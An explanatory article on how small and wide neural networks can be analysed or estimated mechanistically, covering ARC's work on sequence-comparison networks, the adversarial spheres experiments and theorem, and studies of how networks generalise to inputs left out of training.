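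### Three numbers

The next network that ARC analysed has four hidden units and 32 parameters. It takes three numbers and has to find the middle one, which it does correctly 98.5 per cent of the time. A single comparison is not enough, because the position of the middle number depends on how all three pairs compare.

Checking every linear region would still be possible, but ARC no longer considers that an adequate explanation for a network this deep. Its researchers instead used approximate symmetries in the weights, which let one calculation cover several regions. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, each using different symmetries and a different amount of compute.

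The results are less clear-cut than for two numbers. The estimates are only about as efficient as sampling, and ARC is less sure that the explanation is complete. The analysis again led to a hand-built network, which is 99.99 per cent accurate. The trained network makes about 150 times as many errors.

### Ten numbers and a running maximum

With 16 hidden units and sequences of ten numbers, the network has 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. Each unit is either on or off at each of the ten steps, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, although most of them may never occur. Checking the input region for each combination is infeasible. It would also fail as an explanation, because the number of checks would far exceed the roughly 14,000 bits needed to store the weights at 32 bits each.

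ARC therefore looked for units with a recognisable function. After rescaling, two of them, neurons 2 and 4 in ARC's numbering, receive almost nothing from the other units. With their weights rounded to whole numbers, they follow

new n₂ = n₂ + n₄, new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄).

The sum n₂ + n₄ is the largest number so far, or zero if all have been negative. Neuron 4 is active only when a new number exceeds the previous maximum, and its value is the difference between them. At the next step, neuron 2 increases by that amount, so it always equals the running maximum from one step earlier.

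Neurons 6, 7 and 1 build on these two:

new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

Neuron 7 computes how far the newest number is below the running maximum. Neuron 6 does the same for a maximum that leaves out the previous number, and neuron 1 for a maximum that leaves out the number before that. The table shows the rounded weights applied to the sequence 2, 5, 1, 4.

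| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₇ | n₆ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows how these leave-one-out maximums help find the second-largest number. Since n₇ is 1, the newest number, 4, is not the largest. Since n₁ is 0, nothing exceeds 4 once the 5 is left out. The 4 in the last position is therefore the second-largest number.

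ARC extended this pattern by hand to build a network with 22 hidden units that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99 per cent of the time. The trained network has 16 hidden units, and ARC could not match most of them to units in the hand-built one. Only the five described here have simple connections, while most of the other 11 have many strong ones.

The trained weights are only approximately whole numbers, and the errors from rounding them grow for units that depend on several others. An explanation that ignores these errors cannot show why the accuracy is 95.3 per cent rather than 99. ARC concludes that its own explanation is incomplete because it does not lead to an adequate estimate of the accuracy.

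Sampling 10,000 random sequences typically estimates the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that does as well with the same compute. A single estimate could be close by luck, so the test averages the squared error over copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

### Later attempts on the 432-parameter network

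Two readers posted partial explanations in reply to ARC. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and fitted a formula to the signals they receive through the recurrent weights. The formula uses only the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. It accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variance overall, and about 95 per cent in some subsets. However, the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this formula. The other neurons, and how the network tracks positions, remained unexplained.

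The other reader, Martin Keane, found that the network's accuracy rises to 100 per cent if all inputs except the two largest are set to zero. This suggests that the other eight numbers cause its errors. He also found that disabling almost any unit greatly reduces accuracy.

In Keane's account, the hidden state follows a spiral after a large number arrives, and the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. The spiral has the same main shape whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. The two cases are distinguished by a smaller shift in the hidden state, about a quarter of the size.

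A commenter asked Keane to turn this into a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. In his last attempt, Keane worked out which ReLUs are active at each step after a large number. Given that pattern, the remaining steps combine into a single linear map, with a separate map for each pair of positions. Three directions account for 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in the logits when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87 to 93 per cent when it comes second.

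This calculation describes the network more compactly, but it does not yet estimate the network's accuracy. It includes only the two largest numbers, and with only those two the network makes no errors. To predict the 4.7 per cent of wrong answers, the calculation would also have to include the other eight numbers and how they change which ReLUs are active.

### Random networks first

The center's published results since then are about networks with random weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and trained networks to the much harder inductive step.

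Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, follow the distribution of activity from layer to layer without running inputs through the network. They track the means, covariances and, when there is enough compute, higher-order statistics that measure departures from a normal distribution. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method are about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling.

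The advantage is greatest for rare events. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3, and estimated how often it outputs 1. Using about as much compute as 5,695 random samples require, their method had a typical error below 30 per cent for probabilities near one in 570,000. That many random samples would almost always contain no such cases.

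This method cannot handle the 432-parameter network, for two reasons. The network's hidden state has only 16 units, and Wu and colleagues do not know how to match sampling to arbitrary precision in networks of fixed width, even with random weights. The network is also trained, which they name as a key challenge because training gives the weights a structure that the method does not account for. They expect an estimator would need the training history to find that structure.

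Depth is also a problem. On networks with eight hidden layers and a width of 256, the most detailed version of the method does worse than sampling. In June, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) opened a contest to improve on these estimates, again for random networks (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The first phase used networks with 32 layers, and jamesrahenry concludes in *Predicting a network without running* that methods based purely on formulas, as a class, lost that phase.

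The challenge on the 432-parameter network appears to remain open. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director says the likely bottleneck is finding explanations at all. The post gives the center about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, which include automatically finding explanations of trained networks, before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

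## A threshold on the length of a vector

ARC could measure the ten-parameter network's error rate by random sampling. With high-dimensional inputs, however, a learned rule can have errors close to almost every input but be wrong so rarely that 20 million random samples contain no errors. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, showed this for the length rule.

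Each input is a vector of 500 numbers. Half the inputs have length 1 and label 0, and the other half have length 1.3 and label 1. All directions are equally likely, so the classes evenly cover two concentric spheres. The intended rule is a cut-off on length, and any cut-off between 1 and 1.3 gives the same labels. Unlike the balls in the results on depth, these data have a gap around the cut-off.

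### Errors that random samples missed

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs on 50 million examples, each used once, and found no errors when they tested it on 10 million random inputs from each sphere. This puts the average error rate below about 1.5 in 10 million with 95 per cent confidence, but it does not rule out errors on untested inputs.

A search did find errors. It starts from a random input that the network classifies correctly and computes the slope of the loss with respect to the 500 input numbers, holding the weights fixed. It takes a step of size 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss, then rescales the vector to its original length, which keeps the input on the sphere and its correct label unchanged. The search repeats this process up to 1,000 times and stops at the first wrong answer.

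On the inner sphere, the mean distance from the starting point to an error was 0.18. Two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The true mean distance to the nearest error may be smaller than 0.18, because the search does not always find the nearest one.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. In this experiment they lie on the surface that contains the real data, and random sampling could in principle produce any of them. Some researchers had proposed that adversarial examples lie off that surface and built defences on that idea.

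Two-dimensional slices through the input space show why sampling is misleading. In a slice along two random directions, the learned boundary is close to a circle midway between the spheres. In a slice that contains a direction found by the search, the boundary is badly distorted, and the network assigns some points of length greater than 2 to the inner sphere with high confidence. In a slice spanned by two such directions, it misclassifies the entire outer circle. Such slices make up a tiny share of a 500-dimensional sphere.

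With 100 dimensions, the mean distance to an error levelled off at about 0.7, but with fewer dimensions and the same architecture, the search eventually stopped finding errors.

A ReLU network can separate these two spheres without error. The earlier construction for balls, which approximates the square of each coordinate with straight segments, does so with 36 ReLUs per coordinate, or 18,000 in one hidden layer. The trained network was much smaller but had a second hidden layer, and the experiment does not show whether a network of that shape can also do this.

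### A network whose boundary is an ellipsoid

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that they could check exactly. It has one hidden layer of 1,000 units without biases, each of which squares the weighted sum of its inputs. The output unit adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a number w and adds a negative bias b.

The total is a quadratic function of the input. Rotating the coordinate axes removes all products of different coordinates and leaves only squares. If z is the rotated input and sᵢ are the singular values of the hidden weight matrix (the factors by which it stretches each rotated axis), then

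logit = w(s₁²z₁² + … + s₅₀₀²z₅₀₀²) + b.

Dividing by the positive number −b does not change the sign, so the network answers yes when

a₁z₁² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1, where aᵢ = wsᵢ²/(−b).

If all the coefficients are positive, the boundary is an ellipsoid that crosses the i-th axis at distance 1/√aᵢ from the centre. The network is exact if this ellipsoid lies between the two spheres.

On the inner sphere the zᵢ² add up to 1, so the left-hand side is a weighted average of the coefficients and can be as large as the largest one. The output is "no" everywhere on this sphere only if every coefficient is at most 1. On the outer sphere the zᵢ² add up to 1.69, so the left-hand side can be as small as 1.69 times the smallest coefficient. The output is "yes" everywhere on this sphere only if every coefficient is at least 1/1.69, or about 0.592. The network is therefore perfect only if every aᵢ lies in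 [1/1.69, 1], counting ties as correct.

When the researchers trained this network on 50 million examples, all 500 coefficients fell in this range, so the network had learned the exact rule. When they used only one million examples, the network again made no errors on 20 million random inputs, but many of its coefficients were outside the range.

The paper gives two versions of this second result, and in both, most of the 500 coefficients are out of range. The main text gives 325 out-of-range coefficients and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰. The caption of the figure that is supposed to show the same network gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. The two sets of numbers may come from different training runs, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

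An attacker can find these errors without seeing the weights. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) points out that about d² numbers describe an ellipsoid in d dimensions. An attacker who can only query the network therefore needs at most on the order of d² queries, and at least on the order of d.

### Estimating the error rate from the coefficients

To estimate the error rate on the inner sphere, write the input as zᵢ = uᵢ/|u|, where the uᵢ are independent standard normal numbers and |u| is the length of the vector u. The network is wrong when Σaᵢuᵢ²/|u|² > 1. Multiplying by |u|² = Σuᵢ² and rearranging gives

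X = Σ(aᵢ − 1)uᵢ² > 0.

Each uᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, so X has mean m = Σ(aᵢ − 1) and variance s² = 2Σ(aᵢ − 1)². If X is approximately normal, the error rate is Φ(m/s), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. For an accurate network, m is negative, so the error rate is small.

The formula in the paper's main text, 1 − Φ(m/s), has the wrong sign, and its definition of s is missing the square root. The derivation in the appendix is correct.

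On the outer sphere, the same steps give the condition Σ(1.69aᵢ − 1)uᵢ² < 0. The error rate is therefore Φ(−m/s), with 1.69aᵢ in place of aᵢ in the formulas for m and s.

Suppose 250 of the 500 coefficients are 0.496, which is below the allowed range, and the other 250 are 1.096, which is above it. Their average is 0.796, in the middle of the range.

| Sphere | Mean m | Standard deviation s | Estimated error rate |
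|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | −102 | 11.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Outer | 172.6 | 19.4 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The formula as printed would give an error rate of 78 per cent on the inner sphere.

The errors are rare because a random input spreads its squared length over all 500 axes, so the coefficients that are too high nearly cancel those that are too low, and the sum is close to 0.796. An error requires an input concentrated on axes with the wrong kind of coefficient.

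Such inputs are still close to typical ones. On the inner sphere, the network is wrong when more than 84 per cent of the squared length falls on the axes with coefficient 1.096. A typical input has about 50 per cent on those axes. Turning it 21 degrees toward them raises the share to 84 per cent and moves the input only 0.37.

The normal approximation is unreliable for probabilities this small. In this example, the share of squared length on the second half of the axes follows a Beta(125, 125) distribution, so the exact error rate on the inner sphere is about 7 × 10⁻³⁶, far below the estimate. The approximation can also be much too low. If 499 coefficients are 0.796 and one is 10, it gives about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for the inner sphere, but the true rate is about one in 1,200. The published figures of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹ are therefore only rough guides, but the count of coefficients out of range does not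 depend on the approximation.

A network can even ignore much of the input. With 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 hidden units, at least 1,000 coefficients must be zero, so the output doesn't depend on at least half of the rotated axes. The network wrongly answers no for any outer input that lies entirely along those axes. Gilmer and colleagues trained such a network and estimated its error rates at 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

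### Losing and finding the exact rule

Training can also move a network away from the exact rule. In one run, the researchers started the quadratic network from weights with all coefficients in range. Its sigmoid output was 0.0016 on the inner sphere and 0.9994 on the outer one, so every answer was correct. But because the cross-entropy loss was not zero, gradient descent kept changing the weights.

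As training continued, the average loss on test inputs fell, but the loss on the worst inputs the search could find rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the search was finding errors again. The number of out-of-range coefficients grew at a similar rate.

The average loss depends little on any single coefficient. On a random inner input, each zᵢ² averages 1/500, so raising one coefficient from 0.8 to 1.3 typically raises the sum by about 0.001. The sum is about 0.2 below the cut-off, so the answer almost never changes. But 1.3 is well above the allowed maximum, so the network is wrong on inputs along that axis. Making typical answers more confident can lower the average loss by more than these rare errors raise it.

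With enough data, the same loss favours the exact rule. Averaging the learned function over all rotations cannot increase its loss on the full distribution, because rotations do not change that distribution, the logit is linear in the products of input coordinates, and the cross-entropy loss is convex. The averaged function has equal coefficients. If it also gives the two spheres logits of equal size and opposite sign, each coefficient is 2/2.69, or about 0.74, which is in range.

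A finite training set does not have this symmetry, so training can fit accidental differences between directions. An ellipsoid centred at the origin in 500 dimensions has 125,250 free parameters. A million examples is about eight per parameter, while 50 million is about 400. This may explain why only the larger training set led to the exact rule, although the count alone doesn't prove it.

### Error rate and distance to the nearest error

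Gilmer and colleagues proved a theorem that links the two kinds of error for any classifier on the spheres, whatever its architecture. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that it gets wrong, with μ greater than zero and at most one half. In n dimensions, the average distance from a random inner point to the nearest error is then at most of order

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

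The proof uses a known isoperimetric inequality, a result about which sets of a given size have the fewest points nearby. On a sphere, a cap, the part cut off by a flat surface, is farther from the other points on average than any other set of the same size. Errors are therefore farthest from typical inputs when they form a single cap.

In high dimensions, most points on the sphere are close even to a cap. Any single coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap that contains a share μ of the sphere starts at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. Most points have a height near zero, so this is also roughly their distance from the cap.

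| Share of inner sphere with errors | Largest average distance, 500 dimensions | Largest average distance, 50,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.021 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 | 0.027 |

In 500 dimensions, increasing the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires an error rate 10,000 times lower. To keep the distance fixed as the dimension grows, the error rate must fall exponentially with the dimension.

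To see how close real networks come to this limit, the researchers trained 60 of them. They used the quadratic network, the two-layer ReLU network and a ReLU network with eight layers and 29 million parameters, with five training set sizes and four random starts for each. At various points during training, they measured each network's error rate and the average distance to an error. For all three architectures, the average distance was close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate.

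This comparison includes only networks whose errors were common enough to show up in a million random samples. The theorem does not fully explain the distance of 0.18 for the ReLU network with no sampled errors. That network's 10 million correct answers on the inner sphere put its error rate there below about 3 in 10 million. At error rates that low, the theorem allows an average distance of 0.22 or more. If the network's errors formed a single cap at a distance of 0.18, the test would have found almost 300 of them, so they must be rarer and more scattered.

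The theorem does not apply when the error rate is exactly zero, as it is for the quadratic network trained on 50 million examples. Moving errors far from typical inputs on this dataset requires making them extremely rare or removing them.

### Other methods on the same spheres

The spheres themselves do not rule out a robust classifier. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) uses the distances between inputs. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about 1.41r apart. With radii of 1 and 1.3, two inner points are about 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point about 1.64, and two outer points about 1.84.

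Garg and colleagues' method links any two points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41. The inner points then all link to each other, and the outer points have no links. A small change to an input does not alter this pattern. They proved that, with high probability, the resulting classifier withstands changes of up to one eighth of the gap between the spheres, except on an exponentially small share of inputs. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, fails on the outer sphere because outer points are usually closer to inner points than to each other.

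Errors can also depend on the training examples. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLUs to distinguish points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. After training, they moved every training example to the other sphere without changing its direction, and gave it the correct new label. The network misclassified all of the moved examples, even when there were about 60,000 of them, but its error on random test inputs was small. Near each training example, the learned boundary bends far enough to put the matching point on the other sphere on the same side as the example.

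This is a problem for uniform convergence bounds, a common way of proving that networks generalise. These bounds limit the gap between a rule's error on a dataset and its error on the whole distribution, for all typical datasets and all rules that training might produce. The moved examples have the same distribution as ordinary ones, so they also form a typical dataset. Since the learned rule gets all of them wrong, no such bound can give a useful guarantee here. The argument does not cover training with explicit penalties such as weight decay.

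*Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann, 2021) traced the effect to the output bias. Without biases, a ReLU network's logit scales with the input, as in the ten-parameter network, so its answer depends only on the input's direction and it cannot represent a threshold on length.

Now suppose that only the output unit has a bias, B, and that the network fits the training data with a logit of −1 on the inner sphere and 1 on the outer one. Without the bias, the logit of an inner example is −1 − B. Moving the example to radius 1.1 multiplies this part by 1.1, so the new logit is

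1.1(−1 − B) + B = −1.1 − 0.1B,

which is positive, as it should be, only if B is below −11. For an outer example moved inwards, the same calculation requires B to be below −10. If B is above −10, the network therefore gets every moved example wrong.

Bachmann and colleagues proved that infinitely wide networks trained with a squared loss have the same two sharp transitions. Drawing the output bias's starting value from a wider distribution, or using more training examples, moves the network past them. In their experiments, a larger starting bias also removed the effect in a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They conclude that the problem arises because only length matters in this dataset, and that it does not carry over directly to other data.

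Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, tried a two-dimensional version with two opposite quadrants removed from the training data. An ordinary network's boundary flattened in those quadrants, while a network with one-bit weights kept a boundary close to a circle.

### From spheres to other data

The theorem concerns a dataset in which every direction is alike, and this is the main objection to drawing wider conclusions from it. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digits, which vary much more in some directions than in others. They constructed a set that contains 1 per cent of the images but is at an average distance of 6.6 from a random image. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7 per cent and an average distance to the nearest error of only 1.3. They cite another network, trained on adversarial examples,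 with an error rate of 1.4 per cent and an estimated distance of 5.0. On MNIST, errors can therefore be further away without being rarer.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes later theorems that apply to uniformly distributed inputs on spheres, balls and cubes. If a classifier divides such a space into a few sizeable parts, most inputs lie close to a part with a different answer. This can happen even when the learned rule is exact. In a 500-dimensional ball of radius 1, for example, half of all inputs are longer than about 0.9986. With a cut-off at that length, 99 per cent of inputs lie within 0.008 of the boundary.

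Photographs appear to violate the assumption, made in such theorems, that each class is spread out. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of space that each class of images takes up at different resolutions, and found that it shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew.

Even so, higher resolution made the networks easier to fool. The researchers took the most robust of 16 networks at each resolution and measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, this fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another. The total Euclidean distance grew by factors of roughly 1.3 to 2.6 on the three datasets, because the larger images have 39 times as many pixels.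 It would have grown sixfold if the change per pixel had stayed the same. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the networks' architecture.

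## Inputs that training left out

Random sampling could in principle have found any of the errors on the spheres, but it cannot find errors on inputs that its source leaves out. When the training data leave out some inputs, several rules fit every example but disagree elsewhere, as in the comparison example where every training pair begins with 1. Which rule a network learns depends on the architecture, the training method, the starting weights and how the inputs are coded.

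Krause and Reimann (2024), in *Items or Relations*, trained a linear network with nine weights to copy two lists of bits, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). When all weights started at 0, the trained network turned the unseen list (1, 0, 0) into (0.67, 0.33, 0.33). When they all started at 1, it produced (0.33, 0, 0) instead. Both networks copy the training lists exactly. Gradient descent can only add multiples of the training inputs to a unit's weights, so the response to (1, −1, −1), which is perpendicular to both lists, never changes during training.

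### Missing combinations

Suppose the intended rule is the majority of three bits, and the third bit is on in every training example. The answer is then yes whenever the first or second bit is on, so the data also fit the rule "first or second".

| First bit | Second bit | Label in training (third bit on) | Majority, third bit off | "First or second", third bit off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
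| 0 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

The majority rule and "first or second" disagree on two of the four unseen inputs. A single linear unit can represent both rules, and its starting weights can determine which one it learns. With the bits coded as −1 and 1, the third input is always 1 in training, so its weight w₃ and the bias b receive the same gradient, and their difference never changes. In the maximum-margin limit, w₁ and w₂ become equal. On the two inputs where the rules disagree, the third bit is off and exactly one of the others is on, so the contributions of the first two bits cancel and the logit tends to the starting value of b − w₃. The unit therefore learns the majority rule if w₃ started above b, and "first or second" if it started below. If b starts at zero and w₃ is equally likely to start positive or negative, each outcome has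 probability one half.

The result also depends on how the bits are coded. With values of 0 and 1, the maximum-margin solution is w₁ = w₂ = 2 and w₃ = b = −1/2. When the third bit is 0 and exactly one of the first two is 1, the logit is 1.5, so the unit learns "first or second" from every starting point.

### Fits of the lowest degree

*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, a 2022 paper, put forward the hypothesis that larger networks prefer functions of low degree when one bit is frozen in training. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, extended this to other omitted regions. Any function of inputs coded as −1 and 1 is a sum of products of the inputs, each with a coefficient, and its degree is the number of inputs in the largest product. For the majority of three bits, the sum is

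½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃),

which has degree 3. Setting x₃ to 1 gives ½(1 + x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂), which has degree 2 and is exactly "first or second".

The minimum-degree fit is the function that matches all the training values and has the smallest sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree, then at the next degree, and so on. There is only one such function, because averaging two different fits with equal sums would give a fit with smaller sums. A lemma in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) shows that this fit ignores every input that stays fixed in training. If a fit used such an input, replacing the input with its constant value would lower the degree of some terms without changing the training answers.

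Abbe and colleagues proved that a network with fixed random hidden weights learns approximately this fit when training uses a squared loss and changes only the output weights, starting from zero. The proof assumes that the intended function depends on only a limited number of the d inputs and that the activation satisfies a technical condition. The approximation becomes exact as first the number of hidden units and then d grow.

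The proof relies on the fact that a random hidden unit responds weakly to products of many inputs. With d inputs, the squared coefficient of a product of k of them in such a unit is of order 1/dᵏ. To give the product a coefficient of fixed size, the squared output weights must add up to at least the order of dᵏ. Gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest sum, so it replaces a product of many inputs with products of fewer inputs whenever the data allow. With 100 inputs, each additional factor in a product multiplies the required sum by roughly 100.

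Proofs also exist for some linear networks with two or more layers and one frozen input. If the starting weights are small, the output bias accounts for almost all of the frozen input's effect, because it learns quickly while the gradients in earlier layers are small at first. In the single unit above, w₃ and b learn at the same speed, so they share the effect.

Abbe and colleagues tested the account on a version of the majority problem with 40 inputs, of which only three matter. The first two of these were never both off in training. The minimum-degree fit is then

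½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃),

whose sign gives the rule "the third, or both of the others". When only the third bit is on, this function outputs 1, although the majority is −1.

Four kinds of network were trained on 32,768 examples. The network with random hidden weights learned the minimum-degree fit, and a transformer, in which each input position can draw on the others, came close. A network with four hidden layers and a very wide one with a single hidden layer learned functions that included a considerable share of the original product x₁x₂x₃. None recovered the majority function. If a function mixes majority, with share α, and the minimum-degree fit, it outputs 1 − 2α when only the third bit is on, so its yes-or-no answer is wrong whenever α is below one half.

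### Where the account fails

The theorem requires many irrelevant inputs, so it doesn't cover three-bit majority without extra inputs. Leaving out irrelevant inputs can change what a network learns. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on the product of four bits, with one bit frozen. It almost recovered the true function when there were no other inputs, but learned the minimum-degree fit when they added a few irrelevant ones.

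Ordinary ReLU units also do not meet the theorem's condition. With random ReLU units, a product of three inputs is about as hard to represent as a product of four. In one test with x₀ frozen at 1, the network replaced x₀x₁x₂ with x₁x₂, as predicted, but gave x₀x₃x₄x₅ and x₃x₄x₅ equal coefficients. This does not affect the majority example, where the choice is between products of three and two inputs.

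Another exception involves transformers with causal attention, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones. The researchers removed the explicit position information and trained these networks on the product of two bits among 16, with one of the two frozen. The original product kept a coefficient of about 0.5 for two of the eight placements they tried, and at most 0.15 for the other six. Larger learning rates also raised the original product's share in the network with four hidden layers, although it stayed below one half.

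A learner that knows a function's symmetry can do better on unseen inputs than one that prefers low-degree functions. If a learner knew that the three voters in the majority example were interchangeable, it would know that the answer depends only on how many bits are on. Training with the third bit on shows the answers for counts of one, two and three, which settles three of the four unseen inputs. Abbe and colleagues tried a related remedy on another function, penalising a transformer when reordering its inputs changed its output. The squared error on the omitted inputs fell from 8.14 to 0.95.

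The minimum-degree account also makes a prediction for counting rules. Suppose the rule is "at least two of n inputs are on" and training includes only inputs with at most three on. If S is the number that are on, the minimum-degree fit to the values 0, 0, 1, 1 is

S(S − 1)/2 − S(S − 1)(S − 2)/3.

At S = 4 this is 6 − 8 = −2, so a network that learned it would answer no at S = 4 and at every larger S. This is a prediction, because the proof for trained networks does not cover rules that depend on all the inputs. Abbe and colleagues tested a harder counting rule, parity on 15 bits. As they lowered the largest count in training, the network learned less of the full 15-bit product and more of the low-degree products.

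### Simple and complex features

Training data can also contain several features that each predict the label, but no examples in which they disagree. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built such data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each example had 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to determine the label. A simple threshold on the first coordinate separated the classes, with one class between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated across five separate intervals, so a rule using only that coordinate had to switch four times.

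To find out which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers shuffled the values of some coordinates across examples, which broke their connection with the label. When they shuffled the threshold coordinate, the network ranked the two classes no better than chance. When they shuffled all 49 slab coordinates instead, the network ranked the classes as well as before, and its logits stayed essentially the same. The results were the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a network with 2,000 hidden units and 249 slab coordinates.

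When the researchers removed the threshold coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100 per cent accuracy, so the networks were able to learn the slabs. A boundary that used all the coordinates would also have had a much larger margin, so the bias towards large margins does not explain this result.

A theorem in the same paper covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and fixed output weights. One input matches the label, −1 or 1. Another, the slab input, is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other. The remaining inputs are noise. After a few large training steps, the weights on the first input are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab input, where d is the number of inputs.

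The gradients at the first step of training suggest why the network leaves out the slab input. The label times the first input is always 1, but the label times the slab input averages zero if the slab input is −1 and 1 equally often. At the start, noise mostly determines which ReLUs are active, so this average is also near zero over the examples that activate each ReLU. The weights on the slab input therefore get almost no gradient, although the slab input predicts the label perfectly.

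The preference can also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the threshold coordinate uninformative for 10 per cent of examples, so it could predict at most 95 per cent of labels. The other coordinates had seven slabs and predicted every label. Networks of six sizes reached 94 to 95 per cent accuracy on test data, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the threshold coordinate. They reached 98 to 99.9 per cent on the training data, so they must have fitted most of the uninformative examples individually instead of learning the slabs. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not solve the problem.

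Similarly, when images had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4 per cent accuracy. It is hard to say exactly what counts as a feature in such data, so *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

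### When the preference helps

If the intended rule is the simpler one, a preference for simple features is useful. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which rule a network will choose from the number of training examples, N. Each candidate has a total cost in bits:

cost = length of the rule's description + N × average loss per example.

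For example, suppose a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and leaves a loss of 0.4 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 500 bits and leaves 0.1. The intended rule has a smaller total than the shortcut once the number of examples, N, exceeds 450/0.3 = 1,500. Suppose also that a complicated clue, reliable only in the training data, takes 5,000 bits and leaves a loss of 0.05. Its total falls below the intended rule's once N exceeds 4,500/0.05 = 90,000. A network that followed the formula would therefore learn the intended rule only between 1,500 and 90,000 examples. With more data than that, it would learn the complicated clue and become less reliable outside the training data.

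The researchers tested this on a threshold rule, whether a handwritten digit is above or below 5. The digit's colour was the shortcut, and a small watermark, drawn from a different set of patterns for each source of images, was the complicated clue. They could make each feature noisier and make the watermark more complex by adding patterns.

Researchers estimated the length of a rule's description by training networks on each feature separately and adding up the excess loss before the networks learned it. By this measure, a feature that takes many examples to learn has a long description. They then trained networks on all the features together and recorded the number of examples at which the dominant feature changed. The predicted and observed numbers correlated at 0.976.

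This supports the formula, though the two measurements are not fully independent, because both come from training networks on the same features. The networks also moved gradually from one feature to the other, but the formula predicts a sudden switch. Marty and colleagues considered only candidates that use separate features, and expect mixtures to matter in real tasks.

The formula gives one possible explanation for the result with 95 per cent accuracy. The uninformative tenth of the examples accounts for an average of about 0.1 bits per example, so every ten extra examples add about one bit to the slabs' advantage. With enough data, a network that followed the formula would switch to the slabs. Shah and colleagues' networks had enough examples to learn the slabs by themselves, but not necessarily enough to switch.

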